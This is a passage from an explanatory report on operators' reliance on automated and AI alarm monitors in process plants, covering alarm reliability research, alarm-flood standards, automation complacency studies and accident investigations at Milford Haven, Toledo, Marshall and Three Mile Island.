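Designers are more familiar with a different figure of 70 per cent, which comes from a 2007 study by Wickens and Dixon of how reliable an automated aid must be before people do better with it than without it. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each from −2 to 2, according to whether the aid had significantly harmed or helped performance. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77. Below 70 per cent reliability, an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

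Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not only its direction and significance. Their crossing point was 65 per cent, but the interval ran from 39 to 72, and reliability explained only 24 per cent of the variation in the results. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group and using similar tasks, had found that an aid made people perform worse. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point.

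A more basic objection is that reliability is a misleading measure when hazards are rare. It is the share of all decisions that are correct, including every time the monitor correctly stays silent. By this measure, the camera monitor is about 99.999 per cent reliable, even though 1,299 of its 1,300 alarms are false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score slightly higher, though it would miss every hazard.

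Rein and colleagues found this problem in the FAA's software for predicting conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65 per cent mark if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they left those pairs out. They thought the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, was a more meaningful measure for controllers, but in their data it was not reliably related to performance. A supplier's statement that a monitor exceeds the 70 per cent threshold is therefore very weak evidence of whether operators will respond to it.

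### Alarm floods and the standards

Operators also stop responding to alarms that are true but useless. When a large compressor stops, pressures, flows and temperatures across the plant leave their normal ranges, and each can set off its own alarm. The result can be an alarm flood, usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Most add nothing to what the operator already knows, but one may indicate a separate fault.

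The leading guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body. It first appeared in 1999 and is now in its fourth edition. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 cover much of the same material. Under all three, every alarm must call for a defined response from the operator. A signal that needs no response belongs in a log or on a display.

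Engineers apply the principle through alarm rationalisation. They go through the alarms one at a time and decide whether each should exist, where its limit should be, how urgent it is and what the operator should do about it. Then they measure the result. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, gives typical targets for each operator, drawn largely from EEMUA 191, together with the levels at which a company should take action:

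| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Low-priority share | about 80% | under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | about 15% | over 25% |
| High-priority share | about 5% | over 15% |

The daily target allows one alarm every five minutes. HSE's tank example gives an operator about five minutes to deal with a single high-level alarm, so a plant that only just meets the target leaves the operator no spare time if every alarm needs that much attention. The priority shares exist because a "high" label helps only if it is uncommon. In a thesis on alarm data from two companies, Hills found that alarms tended to receive high priority five to six times as often as the standards suggest.

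None of these targets measures how many alarms are true. The camera monitor's 43 false alarms would use only 15 per cent of the daily allowance, and a plant could meet every target in the table even if every alarm were false. The consultancy Human Reliability also says in *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* that alarm metrics alone show little about how operators respond and where they have difficulty.

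### Does better alarm management improve performance?

Fewer alarms should help, but researchers have rarely tested whether they do. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022) reports one of the few experiments with working operators. Eleven operators dealt with simulated upsets under three levels of alarm management, with and without software that carried out routine steps. According to the abstract, both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance, with performance measured by how much material the plant lost to flaring.

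*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021), an earlier account by the researchers, gives more detail on four of the six conditions. A refrigeration compressor tripped at a simulated ethylene plant. While isolating the plant, the operators had to notice that a valve had stayed open although their displays showed it as closed. The unmanaged system produced about 250 alarms, while a "smart" system that adjusted its alarms to the state of the plant produced about five. The automation cut the steps an operator had to take from about 120 to eight.

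Operators reported a much lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant flared about the same amount. The automation reduced both workload and flaring. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 abstract's statement about alarm management. The discrepancy may arise because the later paper used a statistical test that considers workload and flaring together, which can give a significant result when only one of them has changed.

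The test may also have understated the value of a quiet alarm system. The researchers told the operators beforehand that a compressor would trip and a valve would fail, so they knew to look for a second fault. In a real alarm flood, an operator who doesn't expect a second fault has to find it among 250 alarms.

A larger experiment tested alarm rationalisation separately from AI support. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had the original alarms, and the second had the non-critical ones filtered out. The third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI assistant that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed recovery steps. Each participant faced three faults, and only the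 hardest caused an alarm flood.

Rationalisation made no detectable difference to errors in the two easier scenarios. During the flood, fewer people in the group with filtered alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. This is modest evidence of a benefit, because it was one of 31 comparisons between the groups, and chance alone would make one or two look significant. The same group had longer "response times" during the flood. But in that scenario the response time was the time of the operator's last action before the temperature rose sharply, so a longer time may mean that they kept control for longer.

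In Amazu and colleagues' study, the AI assistant produced clear gains in the easier scenarios, where operators needed it least. People who had it reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms to deal with. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. With about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit there.

### Can AI cure alarm fatigue?

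Many alarm filters use simple rules. A short delay can silence a chattering alarm, which switches on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. Other rules can hide the low-flow alarm on a pump that the crew has deliberately stopped, or replace the many alarms that follow a compressor trip with a single message. A machine-learning filter uses the plant's alarm history to find alarms that tend to occur together, or that operators tend to ignore, and groups them, hides them or moves them down the list.

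A filter of this kind has the same trade-off as the monitor whose alarms it sorts. If it removes 95 per cent of the camera system's false alarms and 5 per cent of the true ones, the operator gets about two alarms a day instead of 43. Only about one in 69 of those is true, so the cry-wolf effect may well persist. The filter also suppresses the alarm for one real fire in 20, and the operator has no reason to look for that fire because no alarm sounds.

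Training a filter on past alarms adds further risks. If operators have already stopped answering a certain alarm, the filter can learn from their behaviour to treat it as unimportant. Grouping alarms can also hide an unrelated fault. If valve alarms usually follow a compressor trip, the filter may group the alarm from a stuck valve, like the one in the ethylene test, under the compressor message. Ranking alarms is safer than deleting them because operators can still scroll down the list, but few will have time during an alarm flood.

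The largest recent alarm reduction announced by a supplier appears, from the supplier's account, to have come from ordinary alarm rationalisation rather than AI. In July, Emerson (2026) reported that Romania's largest refinery, Petromidia, had cut its alarms from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. Emerson puts the reduction at "more than 95%", though its figures imply at least 97.5%. Its DeltaV AgileOps software collected the alarm records and ranked the worst nuisance alarms, a few of which caused a disproportionate share of the total. The project team then proposed new alarm limits, priorities and suppression rules, and tested them against recorded plant data. Neither the announcement nor the project summary mentions AI or machine learning.

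The improvement is large, but the refinery still has too many alarms by the usual standards. Emerson's project summary (2026) describes the new rate, about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes, as within recommended limits. It also quotes EEMUA 191 as recommending no more than one every ten minutes during steady operation. At 3.5, an operator gets about 500 alarms a day, above the action limit of 432 in Emerson's own table of typical metrics. Emerson says operators have become more effective, but it publishes no measurements of how quickly or correctly they respond, and does not report whether anyone checked the suppressed alarms for real faults.

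Petromidia's project worked mainly by removing nuisance alarms and alarms that required no action. A false flame alarm from a camera is harder to remove because it requires the same action as a true one until someone has looked. Rationalisation can remove other alarms that compete for the operator's attention, but it can't make the flame alarm more believable. Making it more believable takes a more accurate model or a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as an infrared flame detector, as well as a quick way for the operator to see whether the flame is real.

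## Why do people watch less closely once a machine watches for them?

People learn to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong, but they also tend to stop looking for what a reliable one misses. Psychologists call the second habit automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. The related term automation bias means following a system's advice, or relying on its lack of an alarm, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Even diligent people can do either, because watching for rare events is difficult with or without a machine.

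### Attention fades during a watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew searched the Bay of Biscay for submarines by radar, and missed more of the signals on their screens the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, notes that these observers were highly trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his experiment, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer jump around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the whole decline took 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

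*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent in one laboratory, and from around 70 per cent to just above 50 in the other two. These experiments had about 30 signals an hour, while a plant with one fire a month has one signal every 730 hours. People report a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the laboratory figures may overstate the share of fires a human watcher would report.

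Researchers still disagree about what declines. The watcher may become worse at telling signals from noise. Or, having learned that real signals are rare, the watcher may naturally demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which is like raising a monitor's alarm threshold. Two studies published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about this, and *The vigilance decrement* traces the conflict through later work. The watcher may also have stopped paying attention for a while, in which case a sharper image wouldn't help, though it would help someone who can't distinguish steam from smoke.

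Operators in a busy control room may show less of this decline than Mackworth's volunteers did. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. An operator who adjusts flows and answers calls has a similarly varied task, but one whose only job is to stand by in case the AI monitor fails is much closer to Mackworth's volunteers. Mackworth found that breaks and feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

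### Complacency and competing tasks

Complacency depends on how the machine has behaved. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. In the first, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others.

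People whose system varied in reliability caught about 82 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with about 33 per cent for people whose system's reliability stayed constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. People therefore checked the system worst when it performed steadily, which is what any buyer would want from a monitor.

In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected the faults the system missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in this study therefore depended largely on how people divided their limited attention. They neglected the gauges when they had other work and a machine seemed to be handling the monitoring. This is a concern for plants that install AI to let each operator cover more equipment, as Honeywell expects its control system to do, because the extra duties compete for attention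 with checking the AI.

### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

The most relevant laboratory work for process plants comes from Berlin, where Dietrich Manzey's group uses AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controls keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flows and trend graphs. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the clicks show what each person looked at and when. Participants also have two side tasks, such as writing down a reading every minute.

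The experiments distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a fault that the aid did not flag, from commission errors, in which a person follows incorrect advice from the aid.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. They warned everyone that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the others. The researchers made sure those students noticed the misses. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

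| Error in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had also seen misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

A warning alone had very little effect before the first miss. Experiencing one real failure was more effective, since the two groups performed almost equally at the second miss. The groups were tiny (the percentages are consistent with eight people out of ten in one and two out of eleven in the other), but chance doesn't easily explain so large a difference at the first miss.

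The effect on safety could be considerable. The AI monitor in the earlier example misses one leak in 20. If the operator overlooks 80 per cent of those, the two together miss one leak in 25. If the operator overlooks 18 per cent, they miss about one in 110. Nobody should apply student error rates directly to a plant, but the comparison indicates how much a barrier's strength can depend on the operator's recent experience of failure.

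Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students against its wrong diagnosis. Those who had seen misses looked at more readings while no alarm was sounding, about 19 a minute compared with 14, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others. In an earlier study by the same group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of every function that people will rely on. A plant that drills its crew on missed leaks would therefore also need drills in which the AI names the wrong valve.

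*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A fall in omission errors from 80 to 18 per cent seems to contradict this, unless "prevent" means eliminate. The Berlin results support the review's pessimism about instructions. They don't show how long the benefit of experiencing a failure lasts, because the test followed the training in the same session. An operator might see the automation work correctly for months between failures.

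### Looking without seeing

In a larger experiment, people followed wrong advice even after opening the data that contradicted it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. The first group worked by hand. The second had an aid that named each fault, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student approved.

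Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while students working by hand got 91 per cent right. The most automated aid was the quickest to use. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly. Error rates on that fault ranged from 36 to 50 per cent across the three aided groups and did not differ significantly.

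Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who rejected the diagnosis, and about as much as they had spent when the aid was right. They seem to have opened the readings without taking in what they showed. A company that audits oversight by recording whether operators opened the camera image before accepting or dismissing an alarm would count operators who check this way as careful.

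Pilots can make the same kind of error. Manzey and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study of an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aid when its advice was accurate. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something did not fit.

An imperfect aid can still be useful. In the Berlin experiment, students with an aid correctly diagnosed nearly all ordinary faults and 57 per cent (24 of 42) of those the aid got wrong. At those rates, the aid could misdiagnose about one fault in five before its users did worse overall than people working without it. Real users would probably become more suspicious long before that. But even if users make no more errors overall, they may make them on different faults. An AI model is most likely to fail on unfamiliar faults, which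 may be the ones where the company running a plant most needs independent human judgement.

### Is it wrong to check a reliable monitor rarely?

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that it replaces one label with another and explains nothing. An investigator may say that an operator missed a fault through complacency when the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault. This circular reasoning can end an inquiry before anyone asks why the system needed so much watching.

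Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, raised a different objection. A person who seldom checks a reliable system may be checking it as often as they should. To show complacency, a researcher must work out the best rate of checking and show that the person checked less often. A missed fault does not prove complacency, because even an ideal watcher with several things to monitor will sometimes be looking at the wrong one.

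A simple calculation shows the force of this. Suppose an AI fire monitor stops working without warning once a year (every 8,760 hours) on average, and stays dead until someone tests it. A test takes ten minutes and costs £10. The plant has one fire a month, and a fire that starts while the monitor is dead causes £100,000 of extra damage, so each dead hour costs £137 on average. If the operator tests the monitor every T hours, a failure lasts for T/2 hours on average, and the expected cost is:

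cost per hour = 10/T + (T/2) × 137/8,760

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when T = √(2 × 10 × 8,760/137), or about 36 hours, so a rational operator working twelve-hour shifts would run the test once every three shifts. The operator would run about 245 tests a year and find one failed monitor. Even so, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of a fire during the 18 hours that an average failure lasts, or about one undetected fire every 40 years. After such a fire, an investigator might well wrongly call the operator complacent, even though the operator had tested at the interval that minimises the total.

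The best interval between tests changes slowly with the cost of an undetected fire because it is inversely proportional to the square root of that cost. If the cost rises a hundredfold to £10 million, the operator should test ten times as often, or about every three and a half hours.

The answer is different if "fails once a year" means that a working monitor overlooks one fire a year. A test every 36 hours would not help, because the operator has to look while the fire is burning. Suppose that someone must spot the fire within ten minutes and that checking the camera images takes one minute. That requires 52,560 checks a year. At the same labour cost, they come to about £53,000, which is less than the £100,000 of damage they would avoid, so they are worthwhile on paper. But the person would find only one fire in 52,560 checks, and the vigilance experiments give no reason to think that anyone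 could stay attentive to this task for a year.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that researchers can measure these mental states separately from the final result, and that the concepts lead to predictions that experiments could refute.

The AutoCAMS studies give that reply partial support. For each fault, Bahner and colleagues listed the readings needed to verify the diagnosis, using a method Moray had proposed, and recorded how many each student looked at. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis had looked at 49 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 per cent for students who later rejected it. Incomplete checking therefore came before the error and predicted it, so it is not just a label applied after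 the error. Amazu and colleagues also found that some measures of operators' behaviour in their simulated formaldehyde plant helped predict how well they would handle alarms.

The prediction did not hold for omission errors, since students who overlooked the first missed fault had been looking at readings about as often as those who caught it. The list of relevant readings defines a complete check, but does not show whether one is worth the effort each time, which was Moray and Inagaki's point. Incomplete checking also cannot explain the 11 students who looked at everything and still followed the wrong advice. Complacency is a useful name for a measurable habit of checking too little, but it is usually an inadequate explanation for an accident unless someone has also worked out how much checking the job required and whether the operator had time to do it.

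### Taking over when the machine fails

Checking less also leaves people unprepared to take control. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a process because they regard operators as unreliable, then rely on those operators for whatever they could not automate, which usually includes taking over when something unusual happens. By then the operator has had little recent practice at controlling the plant by hand and may not know how it reached its present state.

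Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the second part of this argument with a simulated navigation task. Some people made the decisions themselves, while others worked with an expert system that did varying amounts of the deciding. When the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide what to do. Before the failure, they had also had less situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. People who had kept some part in the decisions were less affected.

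The 2012 Berlin experiment found a weaker effect. In the last of its five sessions, all the students worked by hand. Those who had used an aid still diagnosed faults as accurately as before. Students whose aid had only named faults or listed actions kept the oxygen level within limits better than in their first session, presumably because of practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than in their first session, after only two hours with it. The difference was statistically significant only when the other two groups were combined, so it is suggestive at best.

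A 2014 meta-analysis looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises it. The degree of automation (DOA) rises as a machine does more of a task or takes over later stages of it, such as choosing and carrying out an action. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with less situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. This is called the "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

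In the meta-analysis, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1. For performance by hand after a breakdown, it was −0.34, based on nine experiments, five of which pointed to a loss. The negative correlation appeared much stronger, at −0.90, where automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both by the Berlin group. If this result holds, it is an important warning for AI systems that correct upsets as well as report them. The meta-analysis used the order of results, not their size, so it cannot show how much performance a plant would lose.

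### From students to control rooms

Students took part in most of these experiments, and the one prominent test with professional plant operators did not find the expected trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Crews tested a pressure relief system using computerised procedures that automated different amounts of the work. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation managed the failure no worse than crews with less, and they scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. In a response to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory data can predict performance in systems this complex.

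Wickens and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2014 meta-analysis, reply that the study did not test their claim. The valve failed, but the computerised procedures kept working, so the crews never had to cope with a failure of the automation. They add that the study, with eight crews in each condition, might have missed a real difference, and that operators reported feeling more out of the loop at higher levels of automation. The first objection is strong. But the nuclear result still matters to a plant, because equipment will fail more often than a good AI monitor, and automated help that keeps working may improve the operators' response. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real control rooms.

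The laboratory sessions also differ from plant work in ways that could push the results in either direction. The Berlin students were new to the task, worked alone and had no reason to fear a fire. An experienced operator knows how the plant usually behaves, has colleagues who may notice something and could be hurt by a mistake. Danger does not guarantee attention, though, as the wartime radar crews showed. A twelve-hour shift is about seven times as long as the 100-minute test, may run through the night and may follow poor sleep. The students met a faulty alarm or diagnosis within two hours, whereas an operator may wait a year, which gives trust far more time to build. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compared students who had worked with the aid for different lengths of time and found that a failure changed behaviour more than a run of correct results did, but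 no laboratory run comes close to a year.

Research on modern AI has not yet filled this gap. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings even for cars, where drivers have used partial automation on real roads for years. Some studies report that drivers glance away from the road markedly more often when the automation is on, but others do not.

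The most direct recent evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Unlike the student experiments, the study followed experienced doctors doing real work over several months. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall. A similar study in a plant would compare how many leaks field operators find on patrol, without AI, before and after the company installs a monitor.

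HSE has started to study this problem through its ThinkSHARP project, which investigates cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a tool, in major hazard and critical infrastructure industries. In March, HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to take an anonymous ten-minute survey about how they use AI to make decisions and solve problems, and to volunteer for follow-up interviews. The consultancy Emlyn Square runs the survey for HSE, and the UK's AI Security Institute funds the project. HSE lists the research among its priorities for 2026/27 and has given its aims but no findings. The survey can show where people use AI and what worries them, but it cannot measure whether they overlook more hazards, because people cannot reliably report what they failed to notice.

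A second British project, CREST's *Behavioural Human-AI Reliability in Industrial Control Systems*, aims to revise methods for estimating human error to cover decisions made with AI. It has no results yet either. Until such work produces numbers, analysts who count an operator's supervision of an AI monitor as a safeguard have no measured failure rate for that combination in a working plant.

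## What happened in plants where alarms sounded but did not lead to the right action?

Accident investigations show in detail how the combination of trained operators and working alarms has failed, although they cannot provide the missing failure rate. The four plants below had conventional alarms, not AI monitors. In each, alarms sounded, but people either could not find the important one or misinterpreted it.

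### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators kept running one of them, a cracking unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The outlet valve of one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the relief system, which led to the flare.

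HSE's investigators found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. About 87 per cent of the alarms in the system were high priority. If alarms of each priority sounded in proportion to their numbers, about 239 of the 275 were high priority, compared with 14 at the usual target of 5 per cent.

The operators had good reason to think the valve was open. Their screens also lacked an overview of the process that might have shown more liquid entering the vessel than leaving it. They kept trying to stabilise the unit, but about five hours after the storm, a pipe at the flare drum failed and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The accident injured 26 people and caused about £48 million in damage.

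HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, inadequate displays and too many alarms. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

A more accurate level alarm would probably have made little difference, because it would have been one more correct alarm among 275. A sensor that measured the valve's actual position could have identified the blocked outlet directly.

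### Toledo, 2022

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes an upset at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which BP ran at the time. The investigators had a log of every alarm. The upset began with excess water in one unit and spread to others. At about 7 a.m. on 20 September 2022, severe vibration broke a drain line. The crew shut down the leaking unit but kept the crude oil distillation unit running. Over the next 12 hours, that unit's control console received 3,712 alarms, about one every 12 seconds.

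At 5:41 p.m., an operator opened a valve to empty a drum that was filling with naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. The naphtha flowed to a tower, but the day shift had closed the tower's outlet and the night shift did not know. The naphtha filled the tower, overflowed through a bypass pipe and, from about 6:09, ran into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces.

The high-level alarm on this second drum, correctly marked as high priority, sounded at 6:10. An operator radioed the field crew at 6:16 or 6:17. By then, the console had received 55 alarms and the liquid had risen above the gauge's range.

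The crew believed the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that refineries use to clean gas. One control-room operator later told CSB that he saw the events as a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this". The control room told the crew to drain the drum as fast as they could. They opened the drains to the flare system and the sewer, but naphtha kept pouring in. Two brothers, an operator and a trainee, then opened more valves and removed a flange, which released naphtha onto the ground.

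A nearby gas detector sounded its horn at 6:39, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The vapour ignited at 6:46 and killed both brothers. Nobody closed the valve feeding the tower until 7:04, 54 minutes after the drum's alarm. CSB estimates the property damage, including loss of use, at about $597 million.

CSB blamed the refinery for relying on people to prevent overflows, failing to shut down, having poor procedures for handling upsets, allowing the alarm flood and not learning from earlier incidents. The operator regularly assigned to the console had worked it alone for less than a month. CSB also criticised the way the industry measures alarm floods. Limiting floods to 1 per cent of the month still allows 7.2 hours, and one operator could face all of it in a single shift.

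The drum's alarm was accurate, but people did not know what the liquid was or where it came from. The control system had evidence of both. The most frequent alarm in the 75 minutes before the fire was for high flow into the drum through the pipe carrying the naphtha. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, and CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The drum's two level gauges also disagreed. One showed that the drum was full. The other calculated the level from the weight of the liquid, using a setting for amine and water, and its reading stopped at about 67 per cent because naphtha is lighter.

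An AI monitor that combined these signs might have warned the crew that they were draining fuel. But a filter trained to hide nuisance alarms could have removed the best clue to the source, the alarm that sounded 22 times in a minute. An operator had already temporarily hidden the tower's two high-level alarms by hand. CSB points instead to delays and similar settings, which stop an alarm from repeating but leave the first one on the screen.

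### Marshall, 2010

The Canadian company Enbridge took 17 hours to recognise that an oil pipeline had ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Its staff noticed the leak alarms, discussed them and decided they were harmless, so an alarm flood cannot explain the delay.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pipe split at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once on a screen in the control room in Edmonton, Alberta. Within five minutes the operator received eight more, including a severe alarm from the leak detection software. The operator reported the severe alarm, and an analyst who specialised in the software examined it.

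The analyst attributed the alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour in a pipe not completely filled with liquid. The alarm then cleared, as it always did after a shutdown, because the oil had stopped flowing. The operator, who had 29 years of experience, and a colleague both said later that they stopped being concerned when it cleared.

Column separation was a reasonable first guess because the line had had three such episodes in the previous 12 months, the latest about a month earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. But the usual remedy is to raise the pressure by pumping in more oil, which makes the spill worse if the line has ruptured.

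The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and got a new leak alarm within eight minutes. Staff again blamed column separation. They also attributed the odd readings to other causes, including a pumping station that was out of service and a leak detection model that nobody had adjusted for the station's closed valves. They pumped for about an hour, stopped, and pumped for another half hour from 7:20.

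The NTSB estimates that the two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81 per cent of the total spill, yet the pressure did not rise. A vapour pocket, the harmless explanation, would have had to be as large as about 3.6 miles of empty 30-inch pipe to absorb that much oil. A running total of the oil pumped is easy to calculate, and it makes that explanation less believable the longer pumping continues without a rise in pressure.

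Enbridge had a rule meant to prevent this mistake. In 1991, its staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company then limited pumping in such conditions to ten minutes. The Tyee (2012) reports that the manager who approved a third restart at Marshall knew the rule's history. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michigan Oil Spill Compounded by Poor Safety Procedures* (2012), a manager suggested that the computer or the instruments might be at fault, and said that if the pipe had ruptured, someone would notice and smell it.

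Residents had been reporting the smell to the emergency services, not to Enbridge, since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters found no source, and the dispatcher told later callers that a crew had already investigated. At 11:17 a.m., a gas company worker who had seen oil on the ground phoned the control room, and staff began closing valves within five minutes.

About 843,000 gallons spilled, polluting the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its findings. The NTSB traced the rupture to cracks and corrosion, and blamed the long delay on organisational failures, including inadequate training of control-room staff. Canada's National Energy Board found that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted alarms and had not followed its approved procedures.

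The leak detector worked, raising its alarm within five minutes of the rupture and again after the restarts. A more accurate detector could still have helped by giving operators more reason to believe the alarm. A safety expert told Inside Climate News that pipeline leak alarms are false 99 times in 100. If a better detector caught the same leaks with a tenth of the false alarms, about one alarm in 11 would be true. An operator looking only for the most likely explanation would still choose a harmless one. Stopping was justified anyway because of the harm that ignoring a real leak could do, which is why a fixed limit on pumping made sense and why breaching it mattered so much.

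### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water to the steam generators. The pressure in the reactor's own cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut down automatically, but the valve failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explains that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Alarms were lit even in normal times, and a shift supervisor told the commission that there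 had never been fewer than 52. A maintenance tag on the panel also covered an indicator light for a valve in the emergency water supply.

The operators believed that the relief valve had closed, as its indicator light suggested. Falling pressure and a hot drain pipe downstream of the valve contradicted the light. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because a valve was already leaking slightly, so the high temperature did not seem important. Another gauge suggested that the cooling circuit had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency water supply.

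More than a third of the reactor's cooling water, about 32,000 gallons, escaped in the first 100 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Operators closed a backup valve after about two hours and 22 minutes, according to BTW Media. Much of the reactor core melted, and the unit never ran again. The commission expected the radiation released to have a negligible effect on people's physical health.

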